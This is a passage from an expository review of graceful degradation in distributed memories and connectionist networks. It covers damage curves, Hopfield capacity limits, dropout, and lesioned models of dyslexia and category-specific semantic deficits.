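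| Share removed | One unit per item | Three units per item | Matrix memory, per bit | Vote of 240 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 48.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The matrix memory is fully distributed and the vote is a crude heuristic ensemble, but their damage curves coincide at these settings, so the curve is not evidence for one over the other.

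They match because both systems add up many weak contributions. The useful part of the total grows in proportion to the number of contributions, while the noise grows only with its square root. A single connection in this matrix memory favours the right answer about 54% of the time, so the memory can be described as an ensemble of 1,000 very weak rules for each output. Hinton and colleagues gave a similar description when they compared connections to small inferences.

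The curve doesn't rule out local storage either. Suppose a local store holds one yes-or-no answer per item and guesses when it has lost the item. It has two units for each of 7% of the items, four for 15%, eight for 20% and nineteen for 58%. Its accuracy at the five levels of damage would be 100, 99.6, 98.6, 92.6 and 84.0%, always within about half a percentage point of the matrix memory. These proportions were deliberately tuned, and the store needs about 13 units per item, so it is not a serious proposal about brains. But a system seems likely to back up some items better than others, and a local store needs only this unevenness to imitate the curve.

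### What counts as a right answer

The table's columns measure slightly different things. Guessing gets half of all bits right, so the last two columns fall only to 50%, whereas the local stores fall to zero.

The choice of score can also change the shape of a single system's damage curve. Suppose each output pattern in the matrix memory has 100 bits, and recall counts as correct only if all 100 are right. Intact accuracy is then about 92%. It drops to 66% with 30% of the inputs gone, 28% with half gone and 0.03% with 80% gone. The distributed memory then scores lower than the look-up table at every level of damage, although it retains far more of each item.

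If a later stage compares the output with all 101 stored output patterns and picks the closest, it picks the right one more than 99.9% of the time, even with 90% of the inputs gone. The right pattern still agrees with the output on about 84 bits, while a wrong one agrees on about 50, give or take 5 or 6. The damage curve is therefore nearly flat. The same damage to the same memory can look like a gentle decline, a rapid failure or no effect, depending on how the output is scored. Scoring had a similar but milder effect on Lashley's maze results, where it determined whether the losses seemed to speed up or slow down.

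### Thresholds, noise and spare capacity

The matrix memory tolerates damage in large part because each output depends only on the sign of its total. When half the inputs are lost, the totals shrink by about half, but most keep their sign. If outputs instead had to reach a fixed threshold, the reduced totals could fall below it.

David Willshaw studied a network with such a threshold, and McClelland extended the analysis in a chapter of his book with Rumelhart. The network's units and connections are either on or off. Storing a pair switches on the connection from each active input to each active output. At recall, an output unit comes on only if it receives a signal from every active input, the same strict rule as in the fragile scheme that Hinton and colleagues described. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and 10 of each active in every pattern, the network can hold about 7,000 pairs,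 compared with 1,000 if each pair had its own input unit. But each output that should come on needs ten intact connections. If a random 10% of the connections fail, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of those outputs still come on, and if 30% fail, only 3% do.

McClelland avoided the problem by leaving the threshold out of the calculation. He used a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, which takes the difference between the average total for units that should be on and the average total for units that should be off, and divides it by the typical spread of the totals. Sensitivity falls as the square root of the share of connections that survive, so removing half of them leaves 71% of it and removing 90% leaves 32%. Leaving out part of the input pattern has the same effect as removing the same share of the connections. McClelland concluded that performance degrades gracefully in both cases.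 But his result concerns the information that remains in the totals, and a damaged network can use that information only if its thresholds fall along with the totals.

He also pointed out that tolerating damage reduces how much a network can store. If a network already stores as many pairs as it can at a given accuracy, any damage will take it below that accuracy. According to the formula for the matrix memory, a memory with 1,000 inputs can store 185 pairs with 99% of bits right if it is never damaged. It can store 93 if it must keep that accuracy after losing half its inputs, and 19 if it must keep it after losing 90%.

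A complete grid might be impractically large, so Kohonen asked how many randomly chosen elements of it are needed. For a single stored pattern of +1s and −1s, about 100 elements per output keep the noise from this sampling to a tenth of the signal. That number doesn't depend on how many inputs there are, as long as the sample is a small part of the grid. He tried the idea on a picture memory with 140 points, using 4,000 randomly placed elements instead of the complete grid's 19,600. After storing two pictures, the memory could reconstruct either of them from a fragment, with some points missing. Kohonen called the design failure tolerant, and the elements left out of it can be treated as damage.

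All of these calculations assume that broken parts go silent. If the broken inputs of the matrix memory instead send random +1s and −1s, the wanted part of each total shrinks as before but the noise does not. Accuracy per bit is then 94% rather than 98.7% with half the inputs broken, and 62% rather than 84% with 90% broken. The harm from removing half the system therefore depends on what replaces the missing signals.

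### A distributed memory that collapses

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield proposed a network that stores patterns with the same Hebbian products but feeds its output back in as input. Each of its N neurons is at +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. The network starts from a cue, such as an incomplete version of a stored pattern. The neurons then update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total input, until none of them changes. Recall succeeds if the final state is close to the stored pattern.

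Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how recall errors change in very large networks as the load, or number of stored patterns per neuron, increases. At a load of 0.10, about 0.1% of neurons are wrong when the network settles on a pattern. The error reaches about 1.5% just below a load of 0.138, above which the stable states close to the stored patterns no longer exist. Amit and colleagues allow that some states that partly resemble a pattern may remain, but random fluctuations would make these decay much faster.

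The calculation also reconciled two estimates of how many patterns such a network can store. Hopfield had estimated from simulations that recall works up to a load of between 0.1 and 0.2. Others had proved that the patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, which is a load of about 0.05 for 10,000 neurons. Both were right, because the network can store many more patterns if a small percentage of neurons are allowed to be wrong.

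Feedback causes the collapse. If the network starts exactly on a stored pattern, the matrix memory formula gives the fraction of neurons whose total input initially has the wrong sign: about 0.4% at a load of 0.138 and 0.5% at a load of 0.15. The two networks hardly differ at this stage, but every neuron that switches to the wrong state sends a wrong input to all the others, which causes further errors. Below the limit, this process stops after a few errors, while above it the errors keep multiplying until the network has left the pattern altogether.

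Damage can push a network past the same limit. Suppose 1,000 neurons hold 100 patterns, a load of 0.10. If 300 neurons die, the 700 survivors form a smaller Hopfield network that still has to hold 100 patterns. Its load is 0.143, which is over the limit.

When connections fail instead, the load stays the same but the noise increases. Sompolinsky analysed this case in 1986, and Mimura, Kimoto and Okada use a related method in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*. They show that if a share c of the connections survives, the random gaps have the same effect as random errors in the connection strengths, with a relative variance of (1 − c)/c. This variance is 0.43 with 30% of the connections gone, 1 with half gone and 9 with 90% gone. When solved for patterns with equal numbers of +1s and −1s on average, their equations give 0.138 as the highest load at which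 recall still works in the intact network. This limit falls to 0.109 with 30% of the connections gone, 0.087 with half gone, 0.046 with 80% gone and 0.028 with 90% gone.

One can also use the equations to find how much damage a network with a given load survives.

| Patterns per neuron | Connections removed when recall collapses | Neurons wrong just before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 8% | 2% |
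| 0.10 | 38% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 6% |

At a load of 0.10, the share of correct neurons falls gradually from 99.9% to about 97% as damage increases, then drops sharply. At a load of 0.05, the sharp drop comes so late that an experimenter who stopped after removing half the connections would report graceful degradation. All three networks are equally distributed and use the same learning rule, so the difference comes entirely from their load.

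As could have happened with Lashley's rats, an average over many Hopfield networks with different loads would hide the cliff.

The effect of damage also depends on which connections are lost. Mimura and colleagues compare random removal with removal of the weakest connections, which resembles the pruning in developing brains. When only a tenth of the connections remain, their formulas give a storage limit of about 0.079 patterns per neuron if the weakest were removed and 0.028 if the removal was random. A network storing 0.07 patterns per neuron would therefore survive the selective pruning but fail under the random damage.

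*The capacity of associative memories with malfunctioning neurons* gives the capacity of Hopfield networks with faulty neurons under the stricter requirement that the stored patterns themselves be stable. Capacity is proportional to the square of the share of neurons that still work, so a network in which half the neurons malfunction can hold a quarter as many patterns. The matrix memory formula gives the same relationship when broken inputs send random signals. The paper presents the result as support for the claim that neural networks are fault tolerant. That is fair for a lightly loaded network, but a network close to its original capacity would fail.

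### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended what they called the classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They went through the popular reasons for preferring connectionist models and dismissed one of them, resistance to damage, as "so obviously a matter of implementation" that it should hardly come up. They thought it was a matter of the physical machinery that carries out a computation, not the computation itself, and so had no bearing on how the mind works.

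Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that damage happens to physical things, so spreading a memory over many units protects it only if those units are in different places in the brain. The units in connectionist models are often mathematical quantities with no definite location. A symbolic computer can also spread the contents of each memory register over physical space, and Fodor and Pylyshyn mention optical storage, chemical storage and registers made out of connectionist networks. The store with three units per item could also hold the symbols of a classical program, and 97.3% of them would survive the loss of 30% of its units.

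They add that a system can resist one kind of damage and be vulnerable to another. A network that tolerates the destruction of any small region might still fail when some other physical property changes, as a computer can when its supply voltage varies.

Fodor and Pylyshyn separately discuss graceful degradation in the sense of coping with unfamiliar tasks. When a task fits no rule exactly, people usually do something reasonable, whereas a rule-based program tends to do nothing. They reply that rules could apply to a greater or lesser degree, and that a program could fall back on general-purpose methods when no specific one applies. They also consider the connectionist models of the time no better, citing a 1986 model of sentence understanding by McClelland and Alan Kawamoto that they say fails quite unnaturally when its input is incomplete.

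Connectionists replied in two ways. Some accepted the word "implementation" but denied that it made the matter trivial. Hinton and colleagues had already written in 1986 that distributed representations were ways of implementing more abstract schemes, such as sets of rules, rather than alternatives to them. But they argued that this kind of implementation adds new abilities, including retrieval from partial descriptions and automatic generalisation to similar items, and that the abstract scheme describes the system only approximately. Paul Smolensky developed this position in 1988. He compared symbolic rules to Newton's laws, which closely approximate the behaviour of a world that actually follows quantum mechanics.

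The other reply was that connectionist models can have structure too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and that only structured symbols explain this. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) replies that this argument assumes connectionists do without structured representations, although many had tried to build them. Smolensky published one such scheme in 1990. It represents "John loves Mary" by multiplying the pattern for John by a pattern for the role of lover, and the pattern for Mary by a pattern for the role of beloved, then adding the two resulting grids. Multiplying the sum by the pattern for a role recovers whoever fills it. The matrix memory uses the same arithmetic, so random damage should blur the answers gradually here too.

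*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's scheme among several proposed answers to the challenge facing connectionists, which was to explain why thought is systematic without simply rebuilding a classical system out of units. The paper says it was generally unclear whether these proposals met the challenge. Connectionists and classicists disagreed about what would count as meeting it.

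Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a smooth decline under damage cannot show that a system has no symbols. Their objection applies much less to the question of whether a brain or a trained network spreads each memory over many parts, because that question is about implementation.

The errors that a damaged system makes can also be evidence about its code. In the standard computer code for letters, "c" and "b" differ by a single bit, so a one-bit fault can turn "cat" into "bat", which has a similar code but an unrelated meaning. In a system whose codes reflect meaning, a similar fault would more often produce a word with a related meaning. This evidence is also about the implementation, but it distinguishes between symbol systems that would have identical damage curves.

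### Measurements that separate the designs

Scores on individual items can distinguish memory designs that have the same average score. Suppose each item has 100 bits, anything missing is guessed, and damage has left both a look-up table and a matrix memory with 90% of bits right. In the look-up table, 80% of the items are perfect and the other 20% are at chance. In the matrix memory, most items have between 84 and 96 bits right and hardly any are perfect. The test must give partial credit to show this difference, because scoring each item only as right or wrong makes partial losses look like complete ones.

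Another test is to damage several identical copies of a system, each at random, and compare which items are affected. In a look-up table, the losses in one copy do not predict the losses in another, whereas in a matrix memory, the bits that had the most opposing crosstalk before the damage tend to fail across copies. Recurring losses do not prove that storage is distributed, though, because a local store with uneven backups would also repeatedly lose the items stored in the fewest units.

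Adding items to a memory shows whether they share parts. If a look-up table gets another thousand items, each with a new unit, the old items tolerate damage as well as before. If a matrix memory of fixed size goes from 101 pairs to 201, its accuracy with half the inputs gone falls from 98.7% to 94.3%, for old and new pairs alike. A local store of fixed size would also become more fragile if new items replaced backup units, but only until each item had one unit left. After that, adding an item would mean losing an old one.

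None of these measurements distinguishes a matrix memory from a vote of rules very well, but it helps to know how correlated the errors of the individual contributions are. The calculation for the vote assumed that the 240 rules were independent, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same data. If any two votes instead have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average of n votes is 0.96 × (1/n + 0.05 × (1 − 1/n)) rather than 0.96/n. The 240 rules are then equivalent to only about 19 independent ones, and the accuracy of the intact system drops from 99.9% to about 81%.

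Damage then has little effect on accuracy. With 90% of the rules gone, the remaining 24 are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and accuracy is still about 75%. A nearly flat damage curve may therefore mean that the rules mostly repeat one another. An experimenter who can record each rule's vote can check this without damaging the system, by comparing its accuracy with what independent rules would achieve. The check is harder if each rule applies only to some inputs, because the number of votes then changes from one input to the next.

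Correlated errors can also indicate a weakness that random damage would not reveal. If the rules err together because they all rely on the same earlier component, destroying that component could disable all of them, even though losing nine rules in ten barely affected the system's performance.

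## Damage tests on trained connectionist networks

A learning procedure sets the connection strengths in a trained network, whereas the designers of the mathematical models chose the storage scheme themselves. Nobody knows beforehand how evenly a trained network's units contribute to its performance. From the late 1970s, researchers damaged such networks to find out, at first to imitate lesions in animals and later to test whether computer chips built this way would survive faults.

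### One memory, two kinds of lesion result

Charles Wood ran an early set of these experiments in 1978. He used a model, based on the matrix memory, that James Anderson and three colleagues had published the year before. Wood removed units and checked which associations the model could still recall. With some lesions, the harm depended on how many units he removed and hardly at all on which ones, as Lashley's principles predict. Other lesions impaired some associations and spared the rest, even though the model stored its memories in the same way in both cases. Neuropsychologists would usually take such selective impairment as a sign of localisation.

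A small invented example shows how one memory can give both results. Eight input units store four items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| B | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| D | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |

Given a cue, the memory produces a blend of the stored responses. Each response's strength is the number of surviving units on which the cue matches that item, minus the number on which it doesn't. In the intact memory, cue A produces A's response at strength 8, B's at 4 and the other two at zero.

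If an experimenter removes any two of units 3 to 8, the correct response has strength 6 for every item and no rival exceeds 2, so these six units look equipotential. If the experimenter removes units 1 and 2 instead, cues A and B each produce both A's and B's responses at strength 6. C and D are still recalled correctly, at strength 6 against a rival at −2. Units 1 and 2 therefore look like a centre for telling A from B, although they store C and D as much as any other units do. They matter more for A and B only because those two items differ only in those units.

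The psychologist Tim Shallice objected that demonstrations like Wood's separated mere associations rather than independent tasks, and that the networks were so small that single units mattered more than they would in a realistic one (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993, *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*). The objection about size is a good one for unrelated items, because two random patterns over 1,000 units differ on about 500 of them, and a small lesion cannot remove all 500. It is weaker for closely similar items, which may differ on only a few units even in a large network.

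### Relearning after damage

Wood's model stored each association in a single step. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski studied damage in a network that had to discover how to use its intermediate units. This was a Boltzmann machine, in which each unit switches on or off at random with probabilities that depend on its input. If x is the total input from other units minus the unit's threshold, the probability of being on is

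P(on) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T))

where T is a "temperature". When T is high the units behave almost randomly, and as it falls the network settles into a stable pattern. To train the network, one lets it settle once with the right answer held in place and once without. A connection becomes stronger if the two units it joins are on together more often in the first condition than in the second, and weaker if the reverse is true.

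In their own chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's book, Hinton and Sejnowski give a fuller account of damage to the network that linked 20 three-letter words to their meanings. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. They added a random amount to every connection of the intermediate units. Those connections had an average strength of 21.5, ignoring sign. Random amounts between −2 and +2 left 98.0% of answers perfect, and amounts between −22 and +22 still left 64.3% perfect.

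Part of this tolerance came from undamaged connections among the meaning units. A preliminary stage of training had given these units 20 stable patterns, one for each word's meaning. If the damaged part of the network produced a slightly wrong pattern, the meaning units could correct it to the nearest stable one. This correction served the same purpose as picking the closest stored pattern in the matrix memory.

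The damaged network also relearned quickly. During its original training, 30 rounds of practice from a similar level of performance had improved it by less than 10%. After damage, the same amount of practice improved it much more, whether Hinton and Sejnowski had added noise, set 20% or 50% of the intermediate units' connections to zero, or permanently removed five of the 20 intermediate units.

They explain the difference by picturing a landscape in which each position is a combination of connection strengths and the height is the network's error. Good combinations lie along the floor of a long, narrow ravine. Original learning moves slowly along the floor, where the slope is slight. Noise mostly pushes the network up the steep sides, where it can easily get back down. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence for distributed representation, because a local store with noise in its connections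 would also be close to a good solution and could recover quickly for the same reason.

Hinton and colleagues called the recovery of words left out of retraining a signature of distributed representation, but the effect was inconsistent. Hinton and Sejnowski retrained the noisy network on 18 of the 20 words. Correct answers rose from 30 to 90 out of 100 for one pair of omitted words, and from 17 to 98 for another. When they retrained it on only 15 words, performance on the other five got slightly worse. A failure to recover is therefore weak evidence about how a network stores words, because the same distributed network recovered omitted words when two were left out but not when five were.

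### Random changes in NETtalk

Sejnowski then worked with Charles Rosenberg on NETtalk, a much larger network with a more realistic task, which they described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and produced the speech sound for the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 intermediate ("hidden") units, 26 output units, and a total of 18,629 adjustable connection strengths and thresholds. They trained it by backpropagation, which works backwards from the errors at the output to calculate how each connection should change to reduce them. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, it chose the right sound 95% of the time.

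Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged a well-trained network by adding a random amount to every connection. Amounts between −0.5 and +0.5 had little effect, even though the average change was 0.25 and the average connection strength was only 0.8. Larger amounts reduced performance gradually. After random changes of up to 1.2 in either direction, the network relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance.

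Averaging explains much of this. About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any one input, so an output unit received strong signals from roughly 16 of them. Sixteen independent random amounts between −0.5 and +0.5 typically add up to about 1.2 above or below zero, while sixteen connections of average strength would contribute 12.8 if they all had the same sign. In practice some have opposite signs, which makes the margin smaller, but the random changes still cancel out more than the learned signal does.

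The scoring also made the network's answers less sensitive to damage. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared each output with the code for every speech sound and counted the closest match as the answer, so an output could shift somewhat without changing the answer.

They concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. That is plausible in a network of this size, but they tested it indirectly, by changing every connection slightly. Removing a unit eliminates all of its contributions and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A network could tolerate slight changes to every connection and still depend heavily on one unit.

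NETtalk's knowledge was spread unevenly over its hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg placed its code between a local one, in which only a few units are active, and a "holographic" one, in which every unit takes part to some extent. Most hidden units helped with more than one regularity of pronunciation, but a few had a recognisable function, such as responding only to vowels. This mixed code was compatible with the network's gradual decline under damage.

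### Engineers look for the worst fault

By 1990 engineers hoped to build neural networks directly into hardware, and many had heard that such networks are inherently fault-tolerant. They needed a stricter test than psychologists did, because a network that loses little performance on average over many random faults can still fail when one important connection breaks.

Several groups found that backpropagation alone often did not produce robust networks. George Bolt asked in the title of his 1992 doctoral thesis whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant, and concluded that they need suitable training or design. Bruce Segee and Michael Carter tested whether removing surplus units during training would make a network more fragile. To their surprise, the pruned networks tolerated faults about as well as the full networks, so the surplus units had apparently given little protection.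 In 1993 Emmerson and Damper damaged networks with various numbers of hidden units on a pattern-recognition task. They saw some graceful degradation, but no clear tendency for networks with more hidden units to be more robust. In a 2017 review, Cesar Torres-Huitzil and Bernard Girau likewise treat fault tolerance as something designers have to secure and measure.

Bullinaria and Chater showed that a network with spare units can still be fragile. Their network had 8 inputs, 8 outputs and 16 hidden units, twice as many hidden units as the task needs. It had to copy its input to its output, except that when the first four inputs were all on or all off, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 were regular and 32 were exceptions. Removing one particular hidden unit caused errors on half of the regular inputs and a quarter of the exceptions, or 120 inputs in total. Removing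 a single connection from an input to a hidden unit caused errors on 93 regular inputs and no exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater were listing the most lopsided effects they could find, and many other units and connections had very little influence.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a network from relying heavily on single units. Suppose an output should equal 1, and 100 hidden units can contribute to it. One unit could contribute 1 and the others nothing, or each unit could contribute 0.01. Both arrangements give the right answer in the intact network, and backpropagation doesn't favor the second, because it reduces only the errors that occur in training. Using more units doesn't guarantee that the network will tolerate damage, either. If one unit contributes +10 and another −9, losing the first changes the output from 1 to −9.

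The reliable way to use spare hardware is to arrange it deliberately, for example by replacing each hidden unit with k identical copies and dividing their outgoing connection strengths by k. This leaves the intact network's output unchanged. With 20 copies of each unit in the last example, losing one copy of the +10 unit lowers the output by only 0.5. Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren analysed this method in 1995 for faults that can leave a unit stuck on or off. They proved that surviving any single fault takes at least three times the original hardware, and found that real problems usually need much more.

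These results are compatible with a later account of why damage curves are smooth, though the two seem to conflict, because smoothness and robustness are different properties. Bullinaria, in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, and attributed its fairly smooth curves to its having many more hidden units and connections than it needed. In smaller networks, he notes, performance on individual items can fluctuate wildly as damage increases. If each unit contributes little, the curve has no large jumps, but it may still fall steeply. Spare units also make each contribution small only if training has spread the computation across them.

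### Training a network to expect damage

Engineers found that a network becomes more robust if parts of it fail while it is learning. In 1990 Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay disabled randomly chosen hidden units during training, and the resulting networks tolerated the loss of units much better. Alan Murray and Peter Edwards reported similar benefits in 1994 from adding noise to the connections. In 2012 Hinton's group reintroduced the random removal of units, calling it dropout, mainly to improve performance on examples the network had not seen in training.

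The effect on the distribution of work follows from a short calculation. Let the contributions to an output be c₁, c₂ and so on, with a target of S. Training silences each unit with probability p and divides the contributions of the others by 1 − p, so that the total stays the same on average. The average squared error is then

(Σc − S)² + p/(1 − p) × Σc²

where Σc is the sum of the contributions and Σc² is the sum of their squares. The first term is the error of the complete network, which is all that ordinary training reduces. The second is the extra error from missing units. With p at one half and a target of 1, it is 1 if a single unit does all the work, 0.01 if 100 units contribute 0.01 each, and 181 for the pair that contributes +10 and −9. Training with dropout therefore favours many small contributions and penalises large ones that cancel. Noise in proportion to the strength of each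 outgoing connection adds a term of the same form.

This protection may not extend far beyond the level of damage used in training. Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained with dropout withstood the removal of units up to roughly the proportion dropped in training, but gained little protection beyond it. They suggested that a network could withstand dropout by forming just enough copies of the information required for its task.

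Copies of units would make the network robust without distributing its knowledge, as they did for the store with three units per item. Training with dropout could therefore improve the damage curve of a purely local store. Two networks with the same number of units and the same accuracy can also have very different damage curves because only one was trained with dropout.

### The kind of damage and the difficulty of the test

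Researchers have mostly chosen one way of damaging a network and assumed that others would give similar results. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this assumption on two published models. They cut connections, removed units, added noise to connection strengths and scaled all the strengths down. In one of the models, which simulates routine action sequences, they also added noise to the units' activity, and every method except scaling had equivalent effects.

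The other model stored knowledge about animals and man-made objects. With one set of training items, cutting connections impaired naming about equally for both kinds, while adding noise to the connections impaired it more for animals. With a different training set, cutting connections impaired naming more for man-made objects. Guest and colleagues traced these differences to statistical properties of the training items, such as how many features each kind had and how often those features occurred together. Because the architecture was the same, the pattern of losses reflected what the model had learned as well as how it stored it.

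The arrangement of the damage matters too. The analysis in *Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory* found that several separate lesions to a memory laid out in space do more harm than one lesion of the same total size, and that long thin lesions do more harm than round ones. If units depend mostly on their neighbours, a likely reason is that thin or scattered lesions have more edge and so deprive more surviving units of some of their inputs. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found that damage to both sides of a two-sided distributed network was far more harmful than the same amount of damage to one side. Curves like Lashley's, which plot performance only against the percentage destroyed, don't show these effects of arrangement.

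The difficulty of the test items also changes the curve. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles* describes a network that chose between offers. Randomly silencing 10 to 75% of the units in a layer was generally not catastrophic, but it impaired difficult choices more than easy ones. Bullinaria gives a reason that applies to many trained networks. The items a network learns first, because they are frequent or regular, usually end up furthest past the threshold for a correct response, so they can lose more support before the answer changes. A test mostly of such items will give a flatter curve than a test of rare exceptions, even in the same damaged network.

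A damage curve can still be evidence about representation if experimenters control these other influences. They would need to train networks with different codes on the same items, to the same accuracy and with equal resources, then damage them in the same way and score each item separately. They would also need to vary the number of items, because a distributed memory such as Hopfield's can degrade gradually when it stores few items and collapse when it is nearly full. The experiments on the Boltzmann machine and NETtalk showed that networks with distributed codes can learn a task and then degrade gracefully, which was an open question in the 1980s, but none compared them with an equally well-trained local network.

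## Brain-damaged patients and lesioned models

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage from stroke, infection or injury. They have usually focused more on which abilities a patient has lost and kept than on how much the patient has lost overall, because a selective deficit seems to reveal the mind's component parts.

A single patient is rarely enough to show that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews a standard example from reading. A patient known as KT could read all the regular and made-up words in his tests but only 47% of the irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Irregular words might just be harder, in which case any damage to a single reading system would affect them first. But another patient, WB, read 90% of real words and could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Difficulty cannot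 explain both patients, because the same kind of word should be harder for both. Many psychologists concluded that readers have two mechanisms: a store of known words, which failed in KT, and a set of rules for turning letters into sounds, which failed in WB.

Not every double dissociation supports this inference. Suppose two tasks rely on the same pool of neurons. As neurons die, the score on task A falls from 90% to 10%, while the score on task B falls only from 60% to 40%. A lightly damaged patient then does better on A than on B, and a severely damaged patient does better on B than on A, although there is only one mechanism. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, as KT and WB do. If both scores can only fall as damage increases, a difference in the amount of damage cannot produce a crossover, so the two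 patients must differ in some other way.

Two patients with opposite deficits might differ only in where the damage is. Lesions in different parts of the visual cortex blind people in different parts of their field of view. Two such patients can show a clear double dissociation, each seeing where the other is blind, even though the cortex is a continuous map with no natural modules. Shallice gave this example in 1988, in a list of systems that could show double dissociations without having separate modules. He saw no evidence yet that two lesions to a properly distributed network could do the same, and small simulations such as Wood's had not persuaded him.

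### Two kinds of reading error from one lesion

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make semantic errors when they read aloud, such as saying "tree" for "forest". Virtually all known patients also make visual errors, in which they say a word that looks like the one on the page. By the usual reasoning, the visual errors come from damage to the processing of letters and the semantic errors from damage to the processing of meaning, but it would be odd if nearly everyone with one injury happened to have the other. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes this co-occurrence as a distinct challenge for neuropsychology.

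Hinton and Shallice proposed an answer in 1991. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings. Its 28 units for letters in particular positions sent signals to 40 intermediate units, which sent signals to 68 units for features of meaning, such as size or colour. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, and this loop pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact pattern for a word. Such a stable pattern is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin.

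Hinton and Shallice then cut connections, removed units or added random noise. They counted the network's final pattern as an answer only if it closely matched one word's meaning and was clearly a worse match for every other word. A single type of lesion typically produced semantic errors, visual errors and many errors that were both, such as "rat" for "cat". Even damage near the output, among the units for meaning, sometimes caused purely visual errors. After severe damage, the pattern could still identify a word's category, such as animals or foods, even when it could not identify the word.

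Damage to the meaning units can cause visual errors because the first part of the network gives similar-looking words similar starting patterns among those units. "Cat" and "cot", for example, share two of their three letters, so many of the same connections carry both. The clean-up loop has to pull their starting patterns apart, towards an animal and a bed. The boundary between the two basins runs close to both starting points, so damage that moves it slightly can send "cat" to the meaning of "cot". The same damage can also move the boundary between "cat" and "rat", whose meanings are already close together.

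Healthy readers also make both kinds of error when words are hard to see. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports this result and simulations in which either degrading a network's input or lesioning the network produces the same mixture of errors. Since the mixture can occur without any injury, finding both kinds of error in a patient is poor evidence of two separate injuries.

### Living and non-living things

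In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described four people who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, but could hardly identify living things. One of them, JBR, identified 90% of pictures of non-living things and 6% of pictures of living ones. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but a snail only as "an insect animal". Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy had described the opposite pattern in a stroke patient, VER, who matched spoken words to pictures correctly for 86% of animals, 96% of flowers and 63% of objects. JBR and VER took different tests, so their scores cannot be compared directly, but each showed a large difference between categories.

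Warrington and her colleagues suggested that people know living things mainly by how they look and non-living things mainly by what they are for. That would explain some cases that don't fit the simpler idea that the brain has one store for living things and another for non-living things. Patients who had trouble with living things also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, and a patient who had lost most knowledge of objects still knew about bridges and windmills.

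Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested whether this idea could reproduce both patterns of impairment. They first asked 42 students to underline words in dictionary definitions. Half the students marked descriptions of appearance, and the other half marked descriptions of function. Definitions of living things had 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one. The ratio for non-living things was 1.4, so even their definitions described appearance more often than function, contrary to Warrington's suggestion about non-living things.

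Farah and McClelland's network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. It learned ten living and ten non-living things, each represented by a random pattern over the name and picture units and some of the meaning units. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and non-living things used 9.4 and 6.7. No unit was reserved for either category. Names and pictures had no direct connections, so the network could name a picture only through its meaning. After each pass through the training items, they shrank every connection by 2%, which favours many weak connections over a few strong ones.

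For each lesion, they chose one type of meaning unit and gave every unit of that type the same chance of being destroyed. They then tested the network on naming pictures and on finding the picture for a name. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right item than to any of the other 19. The scores below are averages over five random lesions at each level, and the "all items" column is the average of the two columns before it.

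| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: non-living | Visual damage: all items | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: non-living |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 88.5% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 51% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 39% | 100% | 73% |

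These scores include a crossover. A network without 60% of its visual units gets 70% of living and 88% of non-living things right, while one without 99% of its functional units gets 100% of living and 73% of non-living things right. Averaging over all the items would hide this and show only a gradual decline as the visual damage increased. The same distributed network can therefore show graceful degradation and a selective deficit at once, although there is almost no selectivity at 20% damage.

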